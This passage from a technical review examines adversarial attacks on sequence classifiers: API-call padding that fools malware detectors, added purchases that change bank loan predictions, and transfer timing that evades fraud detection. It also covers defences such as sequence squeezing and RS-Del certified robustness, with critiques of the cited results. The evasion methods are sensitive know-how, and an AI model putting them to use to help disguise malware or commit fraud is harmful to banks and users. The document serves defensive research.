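connect, connect, connect, read | encrypt, get time, write, delete

The same padding worked in the previous run, but this time the alarm goes off. Adding a second "get time" call would prevent the alarm in both runs, because "encrypt" and "delete" would then be four places apart and could never fall in the same window of four calls.

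In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that takes this variation into account. They ran each piece of malware five times, calculated the padding, altered the program and ran it five more times. A run counted as a success only if the detector labelled the new trace harmless.

Unlike the 2017 attack, their method uses the gradient to choose where to insert each call as well as which call to insert. It can also prepare for variation in two ways. One bases the padding on the longest recorded trace. The other finds padding for the trace that looks most malicious, copies that padding into the other traces, and keeps adjusting it until all of them pass.

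The main target was a detector published in 2022 that combines convolutional layers with a recurrent network and had a reported accuracy of 97%. In feature space, where the researchers edited 2,708 recorded malware traces, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when padding could add at most 20% to a trace, compared with 64.9% for the 2017 method and 26.7% for random insertion. On a second collection, with a looser limit, the new attack reached 99%. On the first collection, it needed an average of 27 added calls (median 12), compared with an average of 202 for the 2017 method.

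The figure of 202 is surprising because Rosenberg and colleagues reported adding only 0.0017% more calls to attack their LSTM, or fewer than two in a trace of 100,000. The newer detector may be much harder to fool. The 0.0017 may also have been a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case they added about 170 calls to the same trace.

The success rate was lower in problem space, where the altered malware had to run again. The table shows the share of runs that evaded the detector when the attacker had full knowledge of it, with the average number of added calls in brackets.

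| Limit on added calls | Padding based on the longest trace | Padding based on several traces |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% (22) | 87.0% (18) |
| 20% | 56.9% (74) | 74.7% (56) |
| 120% | 57.0% (406) | 64.8% (219) |

Digregorio and colleagues also report a problem-space success rate of up to 99%. That figure comes from 72 of 73 runs under the tightest limit, using malware with only a few call types available for padding. At five runs per program, 73 runs cover about 15 programs.

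Even the rates in the table may be too high for malware in general. The number of runs used to calculate them rises as the limit loosens, from 723 to 1,571 for padding based on several traces. This suggests that the researchers counted only programs for which they found suitable padding within the limit.

Variation between runs explains only part of the gap between the two spaces. Real programs were also limited to call types they already imported, while the edited traces had no such restriction. Variation probably does explain why a looser limit did not help, because longer padding has more calls that can end up in the wrong place when the trace changes.

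Digregorio and colleagues then tried the altered malware on a second detector that the attack had not used and that also reads the calls' arguments. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. These evasion rates are weak evidence about commercial products, because the detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware at its recommended setting. The researchers had to make it so sensitive that it wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs.

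The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The true figure may be higher, since ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for damage caused by the alterations.

### Sequence squeezing

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared six defences. One of them, sequence squeezing, was their own invention. It exploits the fact that Windows offers several versions of many functions, such as GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW, which do the same job but handle text differently. If one version is more common in malware, a detector may learn to treat it as suspicious and the other as harmless, and an attacker can take advantage of the difference. Squeezing removes it in four steps:

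1. The defender represents each type of call by 32 numbers, calculated so that calls used in similar surroundings have similar numbers.
2. The defender merges the two most similar types into a group, places the group at their average, and repeats this until the 314 types have become 157 groups.
3. In each group, the type closest to the average becomes the representative. The defender replaces every call in the trace with the representative of its group.
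4. The detector scores both the original trace and the squeezed one. If the scores differ by more than 0.18, the defender treats the program as a disguised attack.

Suppose a padded trace has a malware score of 0.2, and squeezing raises it to 0.7. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.18, so the defence flags the trace. The threshold is the largest difference that Rosenberg and colleagues found among their training programs.

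The detector needs no retraining, because every representative is a call it already recognises, but it has to classify each trace twice. The researchers halved the vocabulary as a compromise. Reducing it to a third lowered accuracy by 7%, while keeping two thirds meant the defence caught 5% fewer attacks.

### Results for the six defences

The comparison used an LSTM trained on a smaller sample of 54,000 programs, with a clean accuracy of 91.81%. The four attacks were a white-box attack that ignored the defence, a black-box attack that used a substitute model, an adaptive attack, and random insertion. Each could add up to 93 calls to a window of 140. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give the share of attacked traces that the defended system detected.

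| Defence | Clean accuracy | White-box | Black-box | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.81 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 77.03 |
| Sequence squeezing | 90.81 | 86.96 | 48.57 | 38.76 | 99.14 |
| Sequence GAN | 64.55 | 50.49 | 57.38 | 13.18 | 97.35 |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.85 | 88.78 | 56.12 | 11.68 | 40.56 |
| Ensemble: regular | 92.59 | 47.91 | 73.00 | 19.65 | 84.54 |
| Ensemble: resampled data | 92.65 | 47.90 | 73.01 | 18.23 | 87.29 |
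| Ensemble: adversarial training | 92.97 | 47.92 | 73.02 | 21.17 | 99.57 |
| Ensemble: shifted windows | 92.27 | 86.27 | 56.79 | 22.72 | 85.55 |
| Ensemble: shifted windows, resampled data | 90.54 | 86.26 | 56.78 | 24.15 | 79.00 |
| Ensemble: shifted windows, adversarial training | 92.21 | 86.27 | 56.79 | 27.19 | 99.34 |
| Adversarial signatures | 91.81 | 75.36 | 75.38 | 11.65 | 99.78 |
| Adversarial training | 91.81 | 48.32 | 12.39 | 11.16 | 99.09 |

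According to the paper's summary, the defences cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. In *Sequence Squeezing*, a later version of the work, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) credit this reduction to squeezing. The 15% figure fits only the white-box results, where squeezing let through 13% of attacks. Squeezing let through 51% of black-box attacks, which the 2019 paper describes as the realistic kind, and 61% of adaptive attacks.

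The white-box results are also odd. An attacker who knows everything about the detector can always use the black-box attack too, so a defence should do no better against full knowledge than against partial knowledge. Yet squeezing, nearest neighbour, the three ensembles with shifted windows and adversarial training all did much better against the white-box attack. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that examples which transfer from a substitute differ in kind from the others. Whatever the reason, the white-box attack was not the strongest one available, so the white-box column overstates how well these defences work.

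**Sequence GAN.** A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce imitations and a second network to tell them from real examples. The defender trains one GAN on harmless traces and another on malware, generates 200 sequences with each, and classifies the generated sequence closest to the suspicious trace instead of the trace itself. This is meant to remove the calls the attacker added. Accuracy on unattacked traces fell to 64.55% because the generated sequences were poor, and some repeated a single call throughout. The adaptive attacker keeps trying until the closest generated sequence is one that the detector classifies as harmless.

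**Nearest neighbour.** This defence works in the same way but uses the closest real trace from the training data. It lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points and did worst against random padding, where it caught fewer attacks than the undefended detector. Part of the reason may be that Rosenberg and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which a single early insertion can inflate. They did not try edit distance.

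Each ensemble defence averages the scores of nine detectors. In the regular ensemble, the detectors differ only in their random starting weights. Other versions give each detector a different random sample of the training data, a window that starts at a different point in the trace, or disguised malware to train on. Five of the six ensembles improved accuracy on unaltered traces, but they needed roughly nine times as much computation. The adaptive attacker fools each detector in turn and puts all the added calls into one trace.

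**Adversarial signatures** are runs of five calls that appear in known disguised malware and never in harmless programs. The defender treats any trace that contains one as an attack. An out-of-place call often creates such a run. This was the best defence against the black-box attack and did not reduce accuracy on unmodified traces, but it requires examples of the attack. An adaptive attacker who checks each insertion against the signatures gets past it 88% of the time.

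The researchers tried adversarial training, replacing 14,000 malware traces in the training data with disguised versions, half made with the black-box attack and half with the white-box attack. Accuracy on unmodified traces did not change, but the retrained detector caught only 12% of new black-box attacks. Like Fujitsu's developers, they generated the disguises only against the original detector.

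Squeezing was clearly the best of the six defences against adaptive attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. To beat it, the attacker pads the trace using only representative calls, which squeezing leaves unchanged, and adjusts the original and squeezed versions together until their scores agree. The tests stopped after ten attempts, so an attacker who made more might do better.

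They left out randomized smoothing because its usual guarantee is stated in Euclidean distance, which makes little sense for a list of system calls. Researchers have since adapted the method to guarantee that a limited number of edits won't change the classifier's verdict.

### Are adaptive attacks harder on malware?

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that several of their defences were based on image defences that attackers had already broken. They argued that adaptive attacks are harder to carry out on malware than on images because the input is a variable-length list of separate items, any change must leave the malware working, and a program cannot be cropped or resized to fit a detector as a picture can. They added that an imperfect defence still stops simple attacks and makes the others require more effort.

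Their own results give the first argument limited support. The adaptive attacks succeeded between 61% and 89% of the time, even though the researchers had designed them for a comparison that included their own defence. But the test used edited traces, so the requirement that the malware keep working, which is probably the strongest of the three reasons, played little part.

*Tarallo* offers better evidence on that point, although Digregorio and colleagues tested it only on undefended detectors, so it is not an adaptive attack. The separate items and variable length of call sequences were a minor obstacle, since a median of 12 well-placed calls was enough. Producing a working program was a bigger obstacle. Success fell from about 98% on edited traces to between 57% and 87% on real runs, and some of the altered malware may no longer have worked properly. Variation between runs, which Rosenberg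 and colleagues did not list, may be the most useful obstacle for a defender, because an attacker trying to beat squeezing in practice would need padding that keeps two scores low and close together on every run.

The usefulness of a partial defence depends on the attacker. Rosenberg and colleagues assumed an attacker with one custom-made piece of malware, who would have to do a lot of extra work if the disguise failed. They considered an attacker with a large stock of malware less realistic. Even a defence that stops 85% of attempts would offer little protection against that attacker, because if the attempts are independent, at least one of ten would get through about 80% of the time.

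### Adversarial training with changes a program can make

Digregorio and colleagues left adversarial training to future work, along with methods for removing useless calls from the trace before the detector reads it. Removing these calls would eliminate the padding itself, but it may be difficult because, as Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out, ordinary programs also make calls that achieve nothing, for example when they look for saved settings that do not exist yet.

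Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, obtained much better results from adversarial training than the 2019 comparison had. They used a type of model found in a commercial antivirus product, which reads a full text report of a program's behaviour in a sandbox, including its API calls and the files it opens. They argued that the inverse feature-mapping problem makes FGSM and PGD poor sources of training examples for this type of model. Training on reports that no real program could produce may weaken a model against real attacks, since making it more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another.

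The AutoRobust system starts from a list of changes that an attacker could really make to a compiled program. An attacking agent learns by trial and error which combinations of these changes fool the model. The researchers retrain the model on the resulting reports, and the agent then attacks the new version. Over several rounds, the agent's success rate fell from almost 100% to close to zero.

The two studies used different models and attacks, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the repeated rounds and how much from the restriction to realistic changes. The near-zero rate also applies only to changes on the list. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues accept this limit and recommend training against every change found to be possible in a careful threat analysis. An attacker could still use a change missed in that analysis, which the model would not have trained against.

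## Bank records with extra transactions added

A bank's record of a client's card payments is a sequence of events, and a client who wants a loan has a reason to make that record look better. Like a malware author, who can add system calls but cannot safely remove them, the client can make new purchases but cannot delete past ones, because the bank keeps the record. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested how few extra purchases are needed to change a model's prediction.

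### What the models predict

Each transaction in their data has a merchant category code (a standard number for a type of business, such as a pharmacy or a bookshop), an amount and a time. The records came from three financial institutions. In two collections, Age 1 and Age 2, the task was to place each client in one of four age groups. In the others, it was to predict whether a client would leave the bank or default on a loan. The average sequence length ranged from 43 to 268 transactions across the collections. The researchers tested convolutional networks and two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the simpler GRU.

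Only the loan task gives clients an obvious motive to add transactions. Hardly anyone needs to hide their age group from a bank, but someone who is likely to default benefits if the model predicts repayment. Adding a few bookshop purchases does not make that person more likely to repay, so the true label stays the same.

### Choosing the purchases

In the main tests, the attacker cannot see or query the bank's model, so they use a substitute. Fursov and colleagues trained the bank's model on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the other 35%. This black-box setup is generous to the attacker, since few outsiders have that many of a bank's records.

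One group of attacks adapts FGSM to transactions, much as Rosenberg and colleagues adapted it to system calls. The attacker follows the substitute model's gradient and picks the closest real transaction. If the attacker can change past transactions, the new one can replace any transaction in the record. In the more realistic version, the attacker appends random transactions to the record and changes only those.

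Another group of attacks, called Sampling Fool, uses a language model trained on transactions instead of words. The model learns to fill in hidden transactions from the ones around them, so it tends to suggest purchases that suit the client. The attacker adds blank entries at the end, has the model fill them in many ways, and keeps the version that best fools the substitute. The researchers found that about 100 versions were enough.

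### How many predictions changed

Fursov and colleagues describe their main measure as the share of clients that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, but their formula gives the share whose label did not change. The results fit the formula, since in one test the figure was 82% although the model's accuracy on clean data was only about 67%. The table therefore shows the share of labels that changed under the FGSM attacks on a GRU, with the number of altered or added transactions in brackets.

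| Task | Clean accuracy | Replacing, black-box | Adding, black-box | Adding, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 56.2% | 51% (1.8) | 53% (4) | 100% (4) |
| Age 2 | 66.3% | 79% (3.5) | 81% (4) | 95% (4) |
| Client leaving | 67.2% | 53% (8.7) | 54% (4) | 65% (4) |
| Loan default | 86.2% | 33% (8.4) | 56% (6) | 86% (6) |

Adding transactions worked at least as well as replacing them. Fursov and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a sequence, which is the only part a client can still influence. They also found that longer records were harder to attack.

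The attack may have corrected some labels that were originally wrong. For loan default, clean accuracy was 86.2% and the attack changed 56% of labels, so accuracy after the attack was between 30% and 58%. The 56% includes both risky borrowers who now look safe and safe borrowers who now look risky, and only the first kind of error helps an applicant.

The paper's summary overstates its results. It gives a success probability of at least 80% with no more than two changes on average, but only one of the black-box attacks on a GRU achieved this. That attack, on Age 2, used the language model to add two purchases one at a time and changed 88% of labels. The same method changed 55% on Age 1 and 45% in the client-leaving task.

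The attacks also transferred unevenly between designs. When the substitute was a convolutional network and the target an LSTM, adding four transactions with FGSM changed 70% of labels on Age 1 but only 20% on Age 2.

### Are the added purchases realistic?

The researchers measured realism on Age 1 by counting how many different categories an attack used, checking how often the added categories already appeared in the client's record, and calculating the perplexity of the altered sequence. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a sequence. A value of 6 means that, on average, each transaction was as hard to predict as a choice between six equally likely options.

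Adding transactions with FGSM did badly on all three measures. It used only 8% of the available categories (about 15 of 187), and only 11% of its additions matched a category already in the client's record. Its perplexity was 17.8, compared with 7.5 for categories picked at random. With the language model, the attack used 77% of the categories, and 58% of its additions matched the client's record. Its perplexity of 6.0 was only slightly better than that of random picks, even though scoring with a language model favours this attack.

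### Two defences against attackers who did not know about them

Fursov and colleagues found that adversarial training with about 15,000 forged sequences was enough to make the model resist most of the attacks. The Sampling Fool attack still worked, though less well.

They also trained a separate GRU to tell forged sequences from real ones. Half of the test sequences were forged, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was at least 99% accurate when the attacker had added transactions with FGSM, and 96.7% to 99.8% accurate when the attacker had used the language model. Its accuracy was only 42% to 66% when the language model had been used to replace transactions throughout the record, but a client cannot carry out that attack.

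Even an accurate detector could cause many false alarms, because few real clients would pad their records. For loan default, the detector was right 98.8% of the time against additions from the language model. Suppose it makes errors at the same rate on padded and honest records, and 100 of 100,000 applicants have padded theirs. It would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 honest applicants.

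None of the attacks took either defence into account. An attacker who knew about the detector could train a copy of it and discard any version of the record that the copy flagged. Sampling Fool already produces about 100 versions. If each had an independent 1.2% chance of getting past the detector, at least one would do so about 70% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the versions resemble each other and the one that gets through must also fool the loan model.

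### A contest between attackers and defenders

The attack that adds transactions has become a standard example. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, uses the 2021 work to illustrate attacks on transaction records. *Looking around you* (2025) uses the FGSM version to test models that also draw on other clients' activity.

A better test of defences came from a competition on predicting loan defaults, which Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) describe in *Designing an attack-defense game*. Attackers could change up to ten transactions in records of at least 300, but had to keep each amount within the usual range for its category. The best attacks replaced existing transactions, which a real client could not do. The organisers scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random client who repays. A score of 0.5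 is no better than chance.

Participants with full access to the original GRU cut its score from about 0.69 to 0.25, so it usually ranked defaulters as safer than non-defaulters. When they attacked each other's models without seeing them, the score fell by only about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret was the most effective defence. The 2021 black-box attacks may have looked stronger because the substitute usually had the same design as the target and was trained on data from the same collection of records. Changing a label is also easier than changing a ranking, since a small shift in the model's output is enough to change the label of a client near the threshold.

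Two defences did well. One averaged the GRU's predictions over nine random samples, each with 90% of the client's transactions. Its score fell only from 0.713 to 0.698 under an attack that used the model's own gradients. This method resembles randomized smoothing but gives no provable guarantee of robustness. The other defence, from the winning team, removed transactions that looked forged and then combined several models based on decision trees. Its lowest score was 0.715, down from 0.753. However, the attacks in that comparison targeted other models, so none was designed to get past the filter.

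A compression-based method may also resist padding. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) looks for cryptocurrency accounts secretly controlled by one person by measuring how well their transaction histories compress together. Histories that share passages compress well together, and many of those passages survive when someone inserts ordinary-looking transactions between them. The researchers tested the method against random noise, made up of such insertions and changes to timing and order, but not against an optimised attack.

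Banks are adopting sequence models much larger than any of the networks used in the attacks on loan and client models described here. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models with up to a billion parameters that the financial company Revolut trained on banking events. Payment companies report using similar models in production, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026).

### When the added transaction is the fraud

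A thief who uses someone else's account also adds transactions to its record, but these are the crime itself rather than a disguise for it. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated thieves who had infected a victim's device and could read a month of past transfers. The thieves trained a substitute fraud detector on old bank data, tested transfers with different amounts and times on it, and made only those it accepted.

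This is partly a sequence attack. The bank's models did not read transfers in order, but they used summaries of the account's history, such as the amount sent in the past day or month, so each theft affected how the next one looked. When the thief planned 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim and knew nothing about the bank's model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) missed 63% of the transfers but caught at least one from 93% of victims. With five transfers of €15,000, it missed 62% and caught at least one from only 68% of victims.

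Across 320 victims, an attacker using the second plan stole €8.1 million from a bank that used the random forest and €16.2 million from one that used logistic regression. These totals are probably too high because they include every transfer the model missed, even when it caught another from the same account. A bank would presumably freeze the account after the first transfer was caught.

Later work on card fraud mostly treats each payment separately. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, assume that a thief with a stolen card does not know its history. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose details such as the amount, learning by trial and error from whether each payment goes through. On synthetic data where the attacker could neither see nor control the history of the card or the payment terminal, 24% of the first 300 frauds got past a random forest, rising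 to only 28% over 4,000. Against a neural network, the rates were 80% and 97%. Histories that the attacker cannot see therefore seem to protect some models much better than others.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) also attacks card-fraud models that read single transactions, using gradients and transfer. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on the test conditions. They attacked a model that predicts loan defaults from single applications. When they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded records that broke the data's rules, such as loans whose instalments did not match the interest rate, only about four successful attacks remained. About 2,800 succeeded when the attack followed these rules from the start and changed only what a borrower could change. In their tests on data with such rules, adversarial training was the best defence for neural networks.

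### What an extra transaction costs

A limit on the number of added transactions is a poor guide to whether an attack is worthwhile. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, set the budget in dollars instead, again for single records. In their example of payment fraud, disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address costs $0.20 and a different type of stolen card costs $20. Averaged over three types of model, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. They also used these costs in adversarial training, one version of which concentrates on the payments that would earn the attacker the most.

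Lunghi and colleagues count failed attempts but don't estimate how much money they would cost the attacker. When the attacker controlled every feature, only 15% of the first 300 frauds got past the random forest, so 255 failed. If each failure used up a $20 card, the attacker would spend $5,100 on failed attempts before the attack became reliable.

Fursov and colleagues considered money only as a limit on the amount of an added purchase. On Age 1, one added purchase changed 91% of labels with a limit of 300 and 96% with a limit of 100,000, in an unspecified currency. They concluded that a purchase's category matters far more than its amount. However, they probably assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model in this test, since one purchase changed far more labels than four did in their black-box test.

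They did not compare the cost with what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose six $20 purchases change a loan decision 56% of the time. The applicant spends $120 and breaks even on average if the loan is worth about $214 to them. The real cost may be close to zero, because the applicant can choose things they would have bought anyway.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than money. The 2021 attacks set a category and an amount for each purchase but not a time, and a model that uses dates might flag six unusual purchases on the day of a loan application. Spreading them over several weeks would look more natural, but the applicant's ordinary purchases would then move the added ones away from the end of the record, where they probably have the most effect. A bank could increase the delay by ignoring the most recent month of transactions, but it would then miss real changes in the client's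 finances.

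## A guaranteed limit on edits for a malware file classifier

None of the defences described so far for logs, system calls and bank records is certified. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first certified defence for sequence classifiers that covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. They tested it on a malware detector that reads a program's file as a series of bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) without running the program.

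### Why guarantees for numbers do not fit files

The Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance used in ordinary randomized smoothing do not suit files. A Windows program begins with the bytes 77, 90 and 144. Adding noise might turn them into 76.9, 90.1 and 144.2, which are not bytes. Rounding would not solve the problem, because bytes that are close in value are often not close in meaning. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for example, 116 can mean "jump if two values are equal" and 117 can mean "jump if they are not equal".

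Inserting one byte also makes the file longer, and Euclidean distance is undefined between sequences of different lengths. Cutting both files to the same length would not help, because an insertion near the start shifts everything after it. Earlier certificates for discrete data had the same weakness because they counted only substitutions. RS-Del uses edit distance instead.

### Voting on shortened copies

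RS-Del works with any base classifier and has four steps:

1. The defender makes 1,000 copies of the file and deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability, such as 97%. The remaining bytes close up.
2. The base classifier labels every shortened copy, and the label with the most votes wins.
3. The defender makes 4,000 more shortened copies and uses their votes to calculate a cautious lower limit on the winning label's true share, meaning its share over an unlimited number of copies.
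4. A formula converts that limit into a number of edits that cannot change the result. If the limit is below one half, the defender gives no verdict.

Huang and colleagues used a 95% confidence level, so there is up to a 5% chance that sampling error makes a given certificate cover too many edits. They trained the base classifier on shortened files because an ordinary network usually does badly when most of its input is missing.

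The method only randomly deletes bytes. This is enough even when the attacker also inserts or replaces bytes, because the deletions only have to make the original and the forgery produce many of the same shortened copies.

### How far a few edits can move the vote

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of a file, and the same random positions are then deleted from the original and the forgery. If the deletions remove all r replaced bytes, the two shortened copies are identical and get the same label. If each byte is deleted independently with probability p, this happens with probability pʳ.

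In the other 1 − pʳ of cases, the copies may differ. At worst, the base classifier votes for the winning label on every one of those copies of the original and against it on every one of those copies of the forgery. If the label's share was μ on the original, its share on the forgery is therefore at least

μ − (1 − pʳ)

The same reasoning covers insertions and removals. An inserted byte exists only in the forgery, and once it is gone, what remains could equally have come from the original. If the attacker removes a byte instead, the same argument applies with the two files swapped. The bound holds for any mixture of r edits.

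With two labels and a majority vote, the result is safe as long as this lower bound is at least one half. Solving for r gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p

rounded down to a whole number. Take a deletion probability of 97% and a vote share of 99%. For 22 edits, 0.97²² is about 0.512, so the share can fall by at most 0.488, to 0.502. For 23 edits it could fall to 0.486, and the label might change. The guarantee therefore covers 22 edits. With 99.5% deletion and the same vote share, it covers 134.

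Huang and colleagues' theorem gives the certified radius as

r* = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋

where ν is the share a label needs to win. With ν = 0.5, this is the same formula. Their proof takes a different route, through the longest subsequence that the original and the forgery have in common. They also derive limits for attackers restricted to certain kinds of edit. An attacker who inserts and deletes bytes but never replaces them faces a limit of 136 in the second example, instead of 134.

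The bound is calculated for the worst-case base classifier, so even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers at most 22 edits with 97% deletion and 138 with 99.5%.

### Results on Windows malware

The base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that represents each byte as eight numbers and applies 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide. It read at most the first two megabytes of a file.

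Huang and colleagues used two collections of programs, each about half malware. Sleipnir2 has about 69,500 programs, and its harmless ones came from a Windows 7 machine with more than 300 software packages installed. VTFeed has about 278,000 programs that people submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. It includes only programs flagged by at least 40 of 68 antivirus products or by none, so it probably leaves out the hardest cases.

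| Collection | Deletion probability | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No defence | 98.9% | none | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | No defence | 98.9% | none | none |
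| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

The paper's main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes: for 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files, the defended classifier was right and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter its answer. This required a deletion rate of 99.5%. On VTFeed, accuracy had already dropped by 12 percentage points at a rate of 99%, where the guarantee covers at most 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues did not test higher rates on VTFeed, partly because its terms of use did not allow them to put it on their computing cluster.

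The median radius is at or near the ceiling in every row, so the votes must be almost unanimous for most files. A better network could therefore barely extend the guarantee. Only more deletion could extend it much further, but that eventually reduces accuracy.

The classifier works even with 99.5% of the bytes missing. Judging by the published radii, a typical Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, which leaves about 1,250 in each copy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because signs of malware may appear in several places in a file, and because some clues, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs, survive random deletion.

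A defender can also strengthen the guarantee for malware by weakening it for harmless files. Few attackers want a harmless program to look malicious, so Huang and colleagues tried labelling a file malware if the base classifier flagged at least 5% of its copies. With 99.5% deletion, this raised the median radius for malware from 137 to 578 bytes and lowered it for harmless files from 137 to 10. They adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of malware missed stayed at about 7%.

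Checking every possible forgery within 128 bytes would take more than 10³⁰⁸ classifications, compared with 5,000 for RS-Del. Certifying the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files at 95% deletion still took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while classifying them all with the undefended network took five minutes. Faster code could probably save much of that time. In a separate measurement on a one-megabyte file at 99% deletion, making 1,000 shortened copies took 8.8 seconds and classifying them took 0.04 seconds.

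### Attacks larger than the limit

Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks against the defence with 97% deletion, where the guarantee covers at most 22 bytes of edits. They tried each attack five times per file and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. HField and HDOS alter parts of the file's header that do not affect how the program runs. Disp moves pieces of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Slack uses FGSM to choose new values for unused bytes, and GAMMA appends sections copied from harmless programs. The last two columns give the attack success rate without and with the defence.

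| Attack | Median size of change | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField (black-box) | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| HDOS (black-box) | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Disp (black-box) | 17.2 KB | 0.8% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% |
| Disp (white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Slack (white-box) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| GAMMA (black-box) | 2.1 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

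The two attacks that made few enough edits for a certificate to cover almost never fooled even the undefended network. The attacks that did fool it changed thousands or millions of bytes, far more than any certificate in the paper covers. RS-Del offers no guarantee against those larger attacks, and its results against them were mixed. In two cases it made the attack more successful.

The 54.1% for GAMMA on Sleipnir2 is also too favourable to the defence, because an attacker could run GAMMA against the undefended network and then submit the resulting files to the defended one. When Huang and colleagues did this, 99.6% of the files got through.

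Voting over shortened copies of a file, each made of randomly kept bytes, may be especially weak against appended data. If an attacker adds two megabytes from harmless programs to a file of 250,000 bytes, nearly nine in ten bytes in each shortened copy come from those programs. Huang and colleagues likewise suspect that the GAMMA and Slack attacks overwhelm the signs of malware.

Deleting more bytes cannot extend the guarantee far enough. At a high deletion probability p, the guarantee covers at most about 0.69/(1 − p) bytes, so covering r bytes means keeping about one byte in every 1.4r. To cover the 17,200 bytes that Disp typically changes, the defender would keep one byte in 25,000, or ten bytes of a typical file. To cover GAMMA's changes, the defender would keep one byte in three million, and most copies would be empty.

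Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a rough measure of the attacker's effort, because attacks that make small edits one after another need more rounds to make a larger change. This argument is less convincing for GAMMA, which adds whole sections at a time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) similarly objects that Slack, GAMMA and Disp can all exceed the 128-byte radius. Huang and colleagues themselves call it an open challenge to certify against changes of thousands or millions of bytes.

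They do give one reason to care about short edits. They ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns, and in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with a short edit. But the results for HField and HDOS suggest that MalConv does not share this weakness.

A defender can guarantee protection against longer changes by assuming that they all fall within one continuous stretch of bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several certified malware detectors, including DRSM, which protects MalConv in this way. Methods of this kind divide the file into blocks, classify each block separately and take a majority vote. Suppose 16 of 20 blocks are classified as malware. An attacker who rewrites three neighbouring blocks can reduce that number only to 13, so the file is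 still classified as malware, however many bytes those blocks contain. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change bytes in more than one stretch.

### Sequences where attacks are shorter

The guarantee could be more useful against attacks that add only a few items. Huang and colleagues suggest applying RS-Del to recorded system calls. In that setting, Digregorio and colleagues' attack needed a median of 12 added calls, which a radius of 22 would cover if the detector still worked with 97% of the calls missing.

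Bank records are harder to protect. Covering the four purchases in Fursov and colleagues' attack would require a deletion probability of about 85%, which leaves about six transactions in a record of 43. The winning label would also need almost 98% of the votes, which seems unlikely for models whose clean accuracy was between 56% and 86%. By the same calculation, the loan-default defence that averaged predictions over random samples offers no useful guarantee. Each sample kept 90% of the transactions, so a single added purchase appeared in 90% of the samples and could, in the worst case, change the prediction on all of those samples.

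### Adapting the guarantee to text

RS-Del uses the same deletion probability for short and long sequences, although long ones can usually lose a larger share of their items. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the probability with length. Above a minimum rate, it deletes each item with probability 1 − k/n, where n is the length and k is a constant, so copies keep k items on average. This makes the proof harder, because an insertion changes the deletion probability as well as the sequence.

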